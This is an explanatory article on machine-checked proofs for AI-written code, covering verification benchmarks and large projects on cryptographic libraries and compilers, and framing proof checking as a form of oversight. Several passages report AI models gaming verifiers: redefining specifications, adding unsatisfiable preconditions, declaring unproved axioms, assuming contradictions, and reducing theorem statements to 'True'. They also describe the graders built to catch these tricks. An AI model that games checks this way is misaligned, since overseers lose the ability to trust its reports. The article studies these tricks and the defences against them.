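# Formal Proofs for AI-Generated Code: What Machine Checking Guarantees, and Why Open-Ended Tasks Are Harder to Oversee

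## Specifications, proofs and the problem of checking AI-written code

In verified code generation, sometimes called vericoding, an AI system writes a program together with a software-checkable proof that the program meets a formal specification. The specification states in logic what the program must do. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which a person writes the specification, the AI system writes the code and the proof, and the person needs only a small program, the proof checker, to learn whether the proof is valid. The underlying discipline, formal verification, dates back to the 1960s, but for most of its history it took so much work that few programmers used it. Its prospects have changed because language models can now write formal proofs, and because they write ordinary code faster than people can read it.

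Software firms have long relied on code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the shared code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, measured how AI coding tools affect this process. They found 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but no statistically significant gain in completed software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the November 2026 version of their paper draws on records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

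Some firms respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Quality did not obviously suffer. Reverts, which undo an earlier change and so give a rough sign of bad code getting through, grew 1.4-fold per developer while pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Still, an AI review is only a second system's opinion of the code, and developers disagree about how far to rely on it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants a human accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company firmly in the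 first camp, instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Tests are the other common safeguard, and they take little compute to run, but each test checks only the input it tries. Suppose a programmer writes a function to return the largest number in a list, and starts the running maximum at 0 instead of at the first element. The function is right for every list that contains a positive number, but for the list −3, −1 it returns 0. A test suite without an all-negative list will never expose the mistake. Nobody can test every input, since there are 2³²⁰ lists of just ten 32-bit integers. In *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark for verified code generation, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call for proofs partly because AI-written code can pass its unit tests and still contain off-by-one errors or wrong updates to a program's state. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that the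 specification allows.

### A worked example: the largest element of a list

The specification of a single function usually has two parts, a precondition that must be true before anyone calls the function and a postcondition that must be true when it returns. They work as a contract in which the caller must establish the precondition, and the function's author may assume it and must establish the postcondition. The caller may then rely only on the postcondition. Dafny's introductory guide (Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier) illustrates this limit with an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. That postcondition is not enough to prove that the function returns 3 when given 3, because a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

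For the largest element of a list, Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a test file that ships with Dafny, has a complete specification and a program that meets it. In plainer notation, with L for the list and n for its length, it comes to this:

```
Maximum(L) returns m
  precondition    n > 0
  postcondition   m is in L
  postcondition   L[k] ≤ m  for every k with 0 ≤ k < n

  m := L[0];  i := 0
  while i < n
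      invariant   m is in L
      invariant   0 ≤ i ≤ n
      invariant   L[k] ≤ m  for every k with 0 ≤ k < i
    if L[i] > m then m := L[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is there because an empty list has no largest element. Both postconditions are necessary. A course file from the University of Utah has a Max function with only the second one, and a program that returned the largest element plus a thousand would meet that specification. Together, the two postconditions allow only one result. Suppose two numbers, m₁ and m₂, each satisfy both. Since m₁ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds m₂, m₁ ≤ m₂. The same argument with m₁ and m₂ swapped gives m₂ ≤ m₁, so the two are equal. The Dafny file includes this theorem, and Dafny proves it without help.

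The loop is the hard part for a verifier, because it may run any number of times, depending on the list, and a verifier cannot check each possibility separately. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true when execution first reaches the loop and true again after every pass through it. In the maximum function, the invariant amounts to "m is the largest of the elements examined so far", plus some bookkeeping about i. For the list 4, 9, 2, the pair (i, m) takes the values (0, 4), (1, 4), (2, 9) and (3, 9), and each pair satisfies the invariant. For the first pair, the claim about examined elements is trivially true because the program has not examined any yet.

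Given the invariant, the verifier must prove three conditions, none of which depends on how long the list is or how many times the loop runs.

The verifier must show that the invariant holds at the start, when m = L[0] and i = 0. The precondition guarantees that L[0] exists, so m is in L. The bounds 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n clearly hold. No k satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0, so the third clause is vacuously true.

For the inductive step, we assume that the invariant holds and that i < n, so the loop runs once more. The new m is either the old m, which was in L by assumption, or L[i], which is in L because i is a valid position. The new i is at most n because the old i was below n. Finally, no element from position 0 through the old i exceeds the new m. The elements before the old i did not exceed the old m, and m never decreases. The element at the old i does not exceed the new m because the loop sets m to that element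 if it is larger than the old m.

When the loop stops, i < n is false. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i = n, and its third clause now covers the whole list. The first and third clauses together are then the postcondition.

The verifier must also show that the loop stops. It does, because n − i shrinks by one at each pass and cannot go below zero. Dafny also proves that every access to the list falls within its bounds. The version that starts the running maximum at 0 fails at the first condition, because the verifier would have to prove that 0 is in every non-empty list L, which is false. The failed proof exposes the bug even if no one has thought of an all-negative list.

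Programs that do the same task can share a postcondition but need different invariants. A 2011 verification competition set a version of the same problem, and Toccata's *FoVeOOS'11 Competition* has a solution that works differently. It starts with two markers, one at each end of the array, and moves whichever marker points to the smaller element inward until they meet. The function returns the position of a largest element, not its value. Its invariant is that no element outside the markers exceeds the larger of the two elements they point to. Someone who only wants to use the function doesn't need to read either invariant or either loop.

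### Two families of tools

The argument about the maximum function is a proof on paper. In a machine-checked proof, software has accepted every step. Two kinds of tool produce such proofs.

Automated verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada), turn annotated code into logical conditions like the three for the loop and pass them to an automatic solver. Dafny uses Z3, which searches for proofs of formulas about integers, arrays and similar objects. The user writes the specification, the code and any hints the solver needs. These are mainly loop invariants, but sometimes also intermediate assertions, auxiliary theorems or an explicit reason why a loop ends. A post on the Dafny blog describes a correct program that Dafny rejects because one loop invariant is missing. The function finds the integer square root of N by starting with r = 0 and adding 1 to r as long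 as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². When the loop stops, the failed test establishes the right-hand inequality, but nothing establishes the left-hand one. Adding the invariant r² ≤ N is enough for the proof to succeed.

Such a rejection is hard to interpret because the specification or the code may be wrong, or the solver may just need a hint. Easy programs often verify without hints. In an experiment described in the same post, researchers removed all the hints from 326 small Dafny programs, and 243 still verified.

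Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, leave much more to the person, who has to construct the proof explicitly. In these systems it is natural to write the maximum function recursively. The maximum of a one-element list is that element, and the maximum of a longer list is the larger of its first element and the maximum of the rest. The proof is then an induction on the list, where the assumption that the function is right for the shorter list serves the same purpose as the loop invariant. People usually issue commands called tactics ("do induction on this list", "split into these cases", "apply that lemma") instead of writing out every inference, and the system expands them into a full formal proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that proof.

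This design descends from Robin Milner's LCF system of the early 1970s, in which only the basic rules of inference could create a value of type "theorem". A badly written tactic could therefore fail to find a proof but could not produce a false theorem. Lean (2026) combines programs and proofs in one language and has several independently written kernels, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error in one.

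A proof assistant takes more labour, but it can handle mathematics that defeats automatic solvers, and it produces a proof that another program can check. A tool like Dafny usually searches for a proof and accepts it in one run, and the user relies on the solver's answer. With either kind of tool, a person or a model supplies the part that the machine could not find by itself, such as invariants in Dafny or tactics in Lean.

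### Finding a proof and checking one

Writing the proof has been very expensive. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system core whose proof dates from 2009. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Most companies found it cheaper to accept bugs than to pay for proofs.

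Proofs are hard to find partly because no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s. But a program can check a purported proof that is written out in full, by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The loop invariant is a small example of this difference between finding and checking. Coming up with "the largest of the elements examined so far" takes some insight into what the program is doing, whereas confirming that it works took three short arguments.

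The checker takes the specification, the code and the proof as inputs, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote them or how. If the steps follow, it accepts the proof, whether an expert thought about it for a year or a language model found it after a thousand failed attempts that it could not explain. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher on verified compilers, concludes that the user has to trust only the specification and the checker, not the model.

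Formal proof is an unusually good fit for AI systems, whose work is plentiful and uneven. Nobody needs to read thousands of lines of generated proof, provided that the statement being proved is the right one. The checker cannot verify that. For example, if a careless specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list could satisfy it.

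### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting code from an untrusted source based on an attached proof is older than language models. George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to be able to run such code safely inside its own protected memory, where a single bad write can crash the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses packet filters as its main example. These are small programs that select the packets a given application needs from all the data arriving over a network.

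The receiver, which Necula and Lee call the code consumer, first publishes a safety policy that formally defines which memory the foreign code may read and write, and under what conditions. The producer computes a logical formula from the finished machine code that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy. It then proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. This check also protects against tampering. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof does still fit, the altered code also obeys the policy.

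Checking took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and happened once, after which the filters ran at full speed with no further safety checks. A digital signature, the alternative many people would choose, establishes where the code came from. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* pointed out the following year that relying on signatures makes safety depend on personal authority, and even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The paper bases the whole scheme on the intuition that proof checking is "believed to be much easier than proof generation".

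The early work had two limits. The policy covered only safety, mainly memory safety, so a filter with a valid proof could still select the wrong packets. The producer also had to find the proof. Necula and Lee generated proofs automatically for their filters, which contained no loops, but they named proof generation as the main practical difficulty and a serious obstacle to wider use.

Language models are a new candidate for the producer's role. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) cast a company that runs a large model as the producer and a user with an ordinary computer as the consumer. In their one case study, they asked GPT-4 for a function that appends a file name to a fixed directory. Its Python version did this but also accepted names such as `../../etc/passwd`, which lead out of the directory to a sensitive file. They then asked for the function in Dafny, where the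 file operations had preconditions that ruled out such names, and GPT-4's first attempt passed the verifier. It passed partly because GPT-4 added preconditions to the function itself, which require callers to prove that the names they pass are harmless. The researchers wrote the preconditions on the file operations by hand, so this single success shows that the scheme can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

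Necula and Lee wanted an operating system to be able to check code without trusting its author, and people now want to be able to do the same with the work of AI systems in general. Oversight here means people's ability to tell whether an AI system's work is good enough to accept or reward. An AI system can produce more code than its reviewers can read, including code that looks right to them but is wrong, and they have no good way to judge from the outside how careful or honest the system is. They do not need to judge this if they can check the work independently of its author, because a valid proof establishes the same thing whether the system that produced it is careful, careless or even hostile.

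## How AI systems write code together with proofs, and how well they do it

Language models rarely produce a valid proof on the first attempt, so systems for verified code generation usually work in a loop. A person provides the specification. The model drafts code and a proof, and the checker either accepts the draft or returns error messages, which the model uses to write the next draft. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this loop on thousands of small tasks.

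### The loop on a small example

One of their tasks asks for a function that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of bits with the lowest bit first, so the list 0, 1, 1 stands for 6. The task file defines the value of a list, in plainer notation, as follows:

```
value(empty list)         = 0
value(b followed by rest) = b + 2 · value(rest)
```

The precondition is that both input lists, v and w, contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the output also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value is value(v) + value(w). The code and the proof are left as gaps, marked in Lean by the word `sorry`, which lets the rest of the file compile.

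The obvious program uses the school method. It goes through both lists together, adds the two bits and the carry, writes down one bit and carries the rest. If one list is shorter, the program treats its missing bits as 0s. The proof is an induction on the lists, but the specification does not mention a carry, so the model first has to come up with a more general statement. If add(v, w, c) is the program's output with an incoming carry c, the statement is

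```
value(add(v, w, c)) = value(v) + value(w) + c
```

Coming up with this takes the same kind of insight as finding the invariant for the maximum function. Say the lists start with the bits a and b and continue as v′ and w′, and let s = a + b + c. The program writes down s mod 2, the remainder when s is divided by 2, and carries s div 2, the whole part. If we assume the statement for the shorter lists v′ and w′, the value of the output is

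```
(s mod 2) + 2 · (value(v′) + value(w′) + s div 2)
    = s + 2 · value(v′) + 2 · value(w′)
    = value(v) + value(w) + c
```

because s always equals (s mod 2) + 2 · (s div 2).

Suppose the model's first draft returns an empty list when both inputs run out. The empty list has value 0, so the model has to prove that 0 = c. It can't, because c can be 1, and the checker reports the goal as unproved. This message helps the model find the bug: the draft drops the last carry, so it computes 1 + 1 as 0. In its second draft, the model returns a one-element list containing c, and the checker accepts the proof for this case.

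Other failures are harder to interpret. A model that tried to prove the original postcondition directly, without the carry, would also get stuck even if its program were right, in which case only the proof would need repair.

In the loop that Bursuc and colleagues used, the model receives the file and returns text for each gap. A script inserts the text, searches it for known ways of bypassing the proof, and runs the verifier. If the draft fails either check, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a limit of five attempts on most tasks. It may rewrite the program between attempts to make the proof easier.

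### Why the specification must stay fixed

Within the loop, the AI system may write the program, the proof, and any helper functions or auxiliary theorems (lemmas), but it must not change the specification or the definitions that the specification uses. In the example above, a system that could redefine "value" so that every list had the value 0 would turn the postcondition into 0 = 0 + 0. Any list of bits would then pass, although the wording of the postcondition had not changed. Adding a precondition that no input meets would also let any program pass. A system that keeps trying until something passes may find one of these tricks without any bad intent. GPT-4's extra preconditions in the case study by Kamran and colleagues were a milder example.

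*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to enforce the lock. Each task in the paper's benchmark is a Lean project of several files, with fixed data types, function signatures and specifications. In one example, a small bank ledger, a specification requires new accounts to have a balance of zero. Markers in the files show where the agent (a model that can run tools and edit files by itself) may write. The grader copies only the text between the markers into a fresh copy of the project, so edits anywhere else have no effect.

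The grader also has a list of permitted axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so an agent that could add its own could declare as an axiom the theorem it was supposed to prove. Finally, a set of rules and a second language model check for subtler tricks, such as making Lean run one program while the proof is about another. Of the specifications that the strongest agent failed to complete, 14% failed because the grader rejected the attempt as cheating. Zhao and colleagues also caught models telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

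A fixed specification may be impossible for any program to meet, and an agent could then waste its whole budget on it. Ye and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a machine-checked proof that no implementation satisfies the specification. A person then reviews the specification and decides what to change. While the team was building the benchmark, this mechanism exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

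### From small functions to textbook algorithms

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues released in September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, with 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The specifications come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. Most of the tasks ask for a single function. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Adding an English description made no significant difference.

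The gap between the languages is partly due to their tools, since Dafny's solver finds many proof steps that a Lean user has to supply. The tasks also differed. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed quality checks, 4,006 came from a collection with no counterpart in Dafny or Verus.

Adding only the hints is easier than writing both the program and the proof. In DafnyBench, an older benchmark of 782 programs, the model gets a finished program with its specification and must add the missing invariants and assertions. Bursuc and colleagues report that success at this kind of task rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

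Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks had inflated the scores on the larger benchmark. For AlgoVeri, they chose 77 textbook algorithms and data-structure operations and wrote equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so that scores in the three languages are comparable. Many of the tasks require an argument about a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a search tree that stays roughly balanced because every path from the root down passes the same number of nodes marked black. It is fairly easy to prove that a single rotation keeps the elements in order, but much harder to prove that a complete insertion keeps the black count equal across paths, because one insertion can disturb the tree at several levels.

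With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. In Dafny, models could usually write valid code and work on the logic. In Verus they often failed to write code that parsed, and in Lean they sometimes used tactics or lemmas that do not exist. Repair nearly tripled Gemini's pass rate in Dafny, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, soon stopped improving and gained at least as much from starting again as from repair.

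Newer models soon solved most of AlgoVeri's textbook algorithm tasks in Lean, on which no model in the earlier evaluation had scored above 15%. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models as ordinary coding agents that could run commands, check their work with Lean as they went and search its mathematical library. Each solved between 69 and 71 of the 77 tasks, or about 90%. All four also solved every task in Verina, a set of 189 easier Lean tasks. The AlgoVeri scores are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, because the models, the tools and the amount of computation all changed.

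Li and colleagues built Maestro on top of these models to help determine why a proof has failed. One agent writes the program and another tests it. Several provers then work on lemmas in parallel, and any prover that fails reports what it tried, what fact it was missing and whether the lemma seems false. A coordinating agent reads the reports and may give a prover better guidance, correct a lemma, abandon a line of proof, or return the program to the agent that wrote it with an input on which it fails. The coordinator acts on a claim that the program is wrong only if Lean has confirmed the counterexample. With Maestro, the same four models each solved 75 or 76 of the 77 tasks.

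One of those tasks was push–relabel, a standard algorithm for computing how much can flow through a network of pipes. The AlgoVeri specification is unusual in how it treats a pipe listed twice. On networks with such a pipe, the standard algorithm's answers are correct by the textbook definition but wrong under the specification. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the standard algorithm, and it passed every test that the testing agent tried. The provers then got stuck on several goals, and one prover found a network on which the program violated its specification. Opus 5 repaired the program, and Maestro proved the new version correct.

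Maestro can also disprove statements. Li and colleagues gave it 600 logical conditions taken from real verification projects. With Opus 5, it proved 589 and disproved the other 11.

### Whole repositories, and slow programs with easy proofs

Agents do worse on larger programs, where many functions depend on one another. The Vero benchmark consists of 43 repositories with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, taken from Python libraries and from projects already verified in other languages. An agent has 90 minutes, and a repository counts only if the agent proves every specification in it. The rule is this strict because, when the agent has written the program itself, an unproved specification may be one that the program violates.

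GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 of the 43 repositories, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2. Ten of the repositories were not solved by any agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied a finished program and asked only for the proofs. These scores may understate what agents can do now, because some of the newer models that Li and colleagues used were not tested and the slower agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out.

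GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and finished 27 repositories, which is surprisingly many for that success rate. A repository has about 63 specifications on average, and if the failures had been scattered at random, the chance of finishing one that size would have been 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000. Instead, the failures were clustered. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left, typically a group that all depended on a few invariants the agent had not found.

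In the repositories that agents finished, lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the lines of proof, and at least one lemma was nearly always used to prove several specifications. Human experts organise large proofs in a similar way. Agents were less flexible about the programs, usually settling on an implementation early and spending the remaining time on its proof, even if a different program would have been easier to verify.

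Ye and colleagues found five cases, across three repositories, in which an agent made its proof easier by replacing a reference algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one. All five replacements were correct, and the agents proved all 250 relevant specifications with them. The same agents proved only 201 when they had to use the reference programs.

The specifications allowed this because they described results, not running times. A sorting specification, for instance, accepts both bubble sort and merge sort. On a million elements, bubble sort may need half a trillion comparisons, while merge sort needs about twenty million. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with Union-Find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group. Models proved the correctness of a version without path compression, the shortcut that makes it fast.

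Zhao and colleagues use a second language model to reject programs that do not implement the requested algorithm. Removing these programs, along with those that cheated outright, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. In Maestro, the testing agent also rejects programs with the wrong complexity. These checks are useful, but they rely on a fallible judge for a property that the proof does not cover. To guarantee speed, an author can add a limit on the number of steps to the specification, and the agent must then prove that the program stays within it.

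Agents did no better overall when they could write their own implementation. In 13 cases an agent finished a repository only when it could do this, but in 17 it succeeded only when it received a complete implementation.

### Verifying software that people use

Cryptography has become a popular choice for larger projects because the programs are fairly small, mistakes in them are serious, and published standards specify exactly what they must compute.

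*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which uses the Verus verifier. Its main test was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used by the messaging app Signal. People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions and trusted facts about the arithmetic. CryptoProver then wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees, without changing the executable code. The fee excludes the human work on the inputs, and the proof covers the portable version of the library, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

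*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on verifying SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. The team's tool, Aeneas, translates a Rust program into Lean functions that have no memory or pointers. For example, a Rust function that changes a number in place becomes a Lean function that returns the new number. This works because the Rust compiler restricts which parts of a program may change which data. AI agents then write proofs about the Lean version.

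A small function from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, shows what such a proof involves. ML-KEM does its arithmetic modulo the prime 3,329, so programs that implement it constantly compute remainders. Division is slow, so the function instead multiplies its input x by 1,290,168, which is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, and discards the last 32 bits of the product to get a quotient. It then subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1, and 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671 is the right remainder.

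The theorem states that for every x below 2 × 3,329, the function returns the remainder and does not crash. Lean reduces this to proving that the result of the second multiplication fits in 64 bits, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the final result is the remainder. A tactic that Ho and colleagues wrote for this kind of goal proves all three automatically.

The whole development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to 1. The work uncovered minor flaws in code that Microsoft had already deployed. Early in the project, one component of ML-KEM took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify an entire additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not calculate a productivity figure from this, because their tools improved along with the agents. People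 now spend more time on the formal version of each standard, which they keep as close to the official text as possible so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line.

#### Porting a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler written and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that whenever it successfully compiles a C program with no undefined operations, the resulting assembly code does only what the C program permits. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ported the compiler's verified core to Lean. One expert directed a group of AI agents working in parallel, and the port took about six weeks.

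The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. The translation compiled, but other agents audited it against the original and found 1,091 theorems whose statements the translating agents had reduced to "True". Lean would have accepted proofs of all of them, but those proofs would have established nothing about the compiler. After 11 broad rounds of review and repair, the statements were ready to be frozen, and the agents began the main work on the proofs. They eventually discharged all 4,908 recorded obligations.

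The review had to come before the lock because AI agents had written the Lean specification. Wang and colleagues had no formal proof that it matched the Rocq original, so they also compared the two compilers on 18,807 test programs. The Lean and Rocq versions produced identical code in an important intermediate language after each of nine stages of compilation.

The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages during the main work. Nearly 89% were about workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. Once the port was complete, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler while keeping its main theorem proved. Test programs compiled by the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled by the original CompCert. For the improved Rocq version, the saving was 2.3%. Each language had only one run, so the difference is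 weak evidence about Lean and Rocq themselves. But in both runs an agent changed a large verified program and repaired its proof, a kind of maintenance that used to require an expert.

#### Signal's protocol library

Google DeepMind announced the largest of these projects in November 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, produced proofs about libsignal, the library that implements the Signal protocol, on which WhatsApp and Google Messages also base their encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team verified the compiled program for a common type of Arm processor, not the source code, so the proof also covers errors introduced by the compiler.

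So the agents first had to describe the machine in Lean, including its instructions, registers and memory and the way Linux runs a process. People and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions of the binary. The agents also audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for human review. The effort took four weeks.

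One property they proved is that messages stay protected before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. Signal achieves this by continually changing its keys, so someone who steals the current keys cannot work out the old ones and eventually cannot read new messages either. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

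As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of libsignal. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is mainly evidence that the specification is strong enough to exclude these bugs, and two known bugs are a small sample. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

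The proofs cover only part of the app, including conversations between two people but not group chats, and the researchers assumed that some of the underlying cryptographic functions were secure without verifying their code, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé*. DeepMind's team also had a head start from earlier formal work on smaller parts of the code. Some of that work was done in Signal Shot, a public project that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the entire app. Still, DeepMind's researchers say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI.

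### What the proofs cost

The manual projects that everyone uses for comparison are seL4, the verified operating-system core, and CompCert. Wang and colleagues put the first verified version of CompCert at about three person-years of work, spread over five years. (The "twenty years" and "six" that Tom's Hardware gives for the two are loose versions of such figures.)

| Project | Software | Size of the formal work | Reported effort |
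|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | C compiler | 42,000 lines of Rocq, program and proof together | About 3 person-years |
| curve25519-dalek | Rust library | Internal specifications and proofs in Verus | 11.4 hours and $467 in model fees, given the contracts and trusted facts |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean | Recently, about a week of agent time and a few days of review per added algorithm |
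| CompCert4Lean | Port of the compiler's verified core | 4,908 proof obligations | One expert for about six weeks, plus agents |
| libsignal | Compiled protocol library | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |

The drop is large, but smaller than the table suggests. The older figures count all the labour, including inventing the methods, whereas most of the newer ones are calendar times or fees for a job that somebody else had prepared. For example, CompCert's designers had to work out how to verify an optimising compiler, while the agents that ported it had the finished theorems and proofs to work from. A comparison of old and new methods on the same task would be more informative, and Lean has one for the borrow checker of the programming language Move, a component that controls how programs may refer to data. Verifying it with AI assistance took 27 working days.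 Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long, but nobody tested that estimate.

The amount of computation required is also mostly unknown. Infobae reports that Google declined to reveal what the Signal analysis cost and did not say whether it plans to sell verification as a service. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind suggested that banks and other firms that cannot tolerate errors might want to prove properties of their software. His colleague Swarat Chaudhuri was more cautious, saying that the method is a long way from applying to all the world's software. He also wants people to stay involved in setting the goals. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, he compared a system in which AI writes both the goals and the proofs to one that takes exams it has written itself.

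Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that AI would make verification mainstream. He argued that language models make proofs easy to produce, and that people will want a proof in place of a human review if AI writes most of their code. The projects of 2026 support the first point well. They provide less evidence for the second, because nearly all of them came from research teams and dealt with compilers or cryptography, where the case for verification was strong long before AI.

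These fields also had unusually good specifications. Ho and colleagues could follow published standards, and Wang and colleagues could copy theorems that experts had refined over many years. Most business software has nothing comparable, and its owners may not know exactly what they want it to do in every case. Kleppmann expects the hard part to move from writing proofs to writing specifications.

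## Proof checking as a training signal, and the comparison with games

Developers can use a proof checker to train a model as well as to check its finished work. The model attempts a task many times, the checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because the scores come from an automatic check instead of the judgement of a person or a trained model.

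Board games are the best-known precedent. The rules of Go never change, every finished game has a definite result, and a computer can play millions of games without a person judging who won. Proof checking is similar. The rules of inference are fixed, a proof is either valid or invalid, and the number of trials is limited only by the available computation. The score is also hard to cheat, because a checker that works as intended rejects every invalid proof, however it is written. By contrast, a model trained on unit tests can learn to pass them with a wrong program, and a model trained on a learned judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

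### From AlphaZero to AlphaProof

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone by playing both sides of every game. Its neural network took a position and produced a probability for each move, along with an estimate, v, of the final result. A search then used these outputs to look ahead along the most promising lines, which usually gave better move probabilities than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position in the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

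```
(z − v)²  −  Σ π(a) · log p(a)
```

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, π(a) is the probability after the search, and the sum runs over all moves. (The full formula has a third term that discourages large weights.) The first term is small when the network's estimate is close to the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, so the network learns to see at a glance what it previously needed a search to find. The next search then starts from a better guess.

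AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its training games alone. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

Google DeepMind later applied this method to proofs in Lean with AlphaProof, a predecessor of AlphaProof Code, which produced the proofs about Signal's library. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position consists of the goals that remain to be proved and the facts available for each. A move is a tactic, and each move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a search looks ahead. The main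 change to the search is in how it handles tactics that split one goal into several. A proof of "P and Q", for example, needs a proof of P and a proof of Q, so AlphaProof values such a position by its hardest goal.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single theorem from which a system could reach all the others by playing. AlphaProof therefore needed a huge supply of statements to train on. Few existed in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a language model to translate problems from mathematical English into Lean. It turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many different ways.

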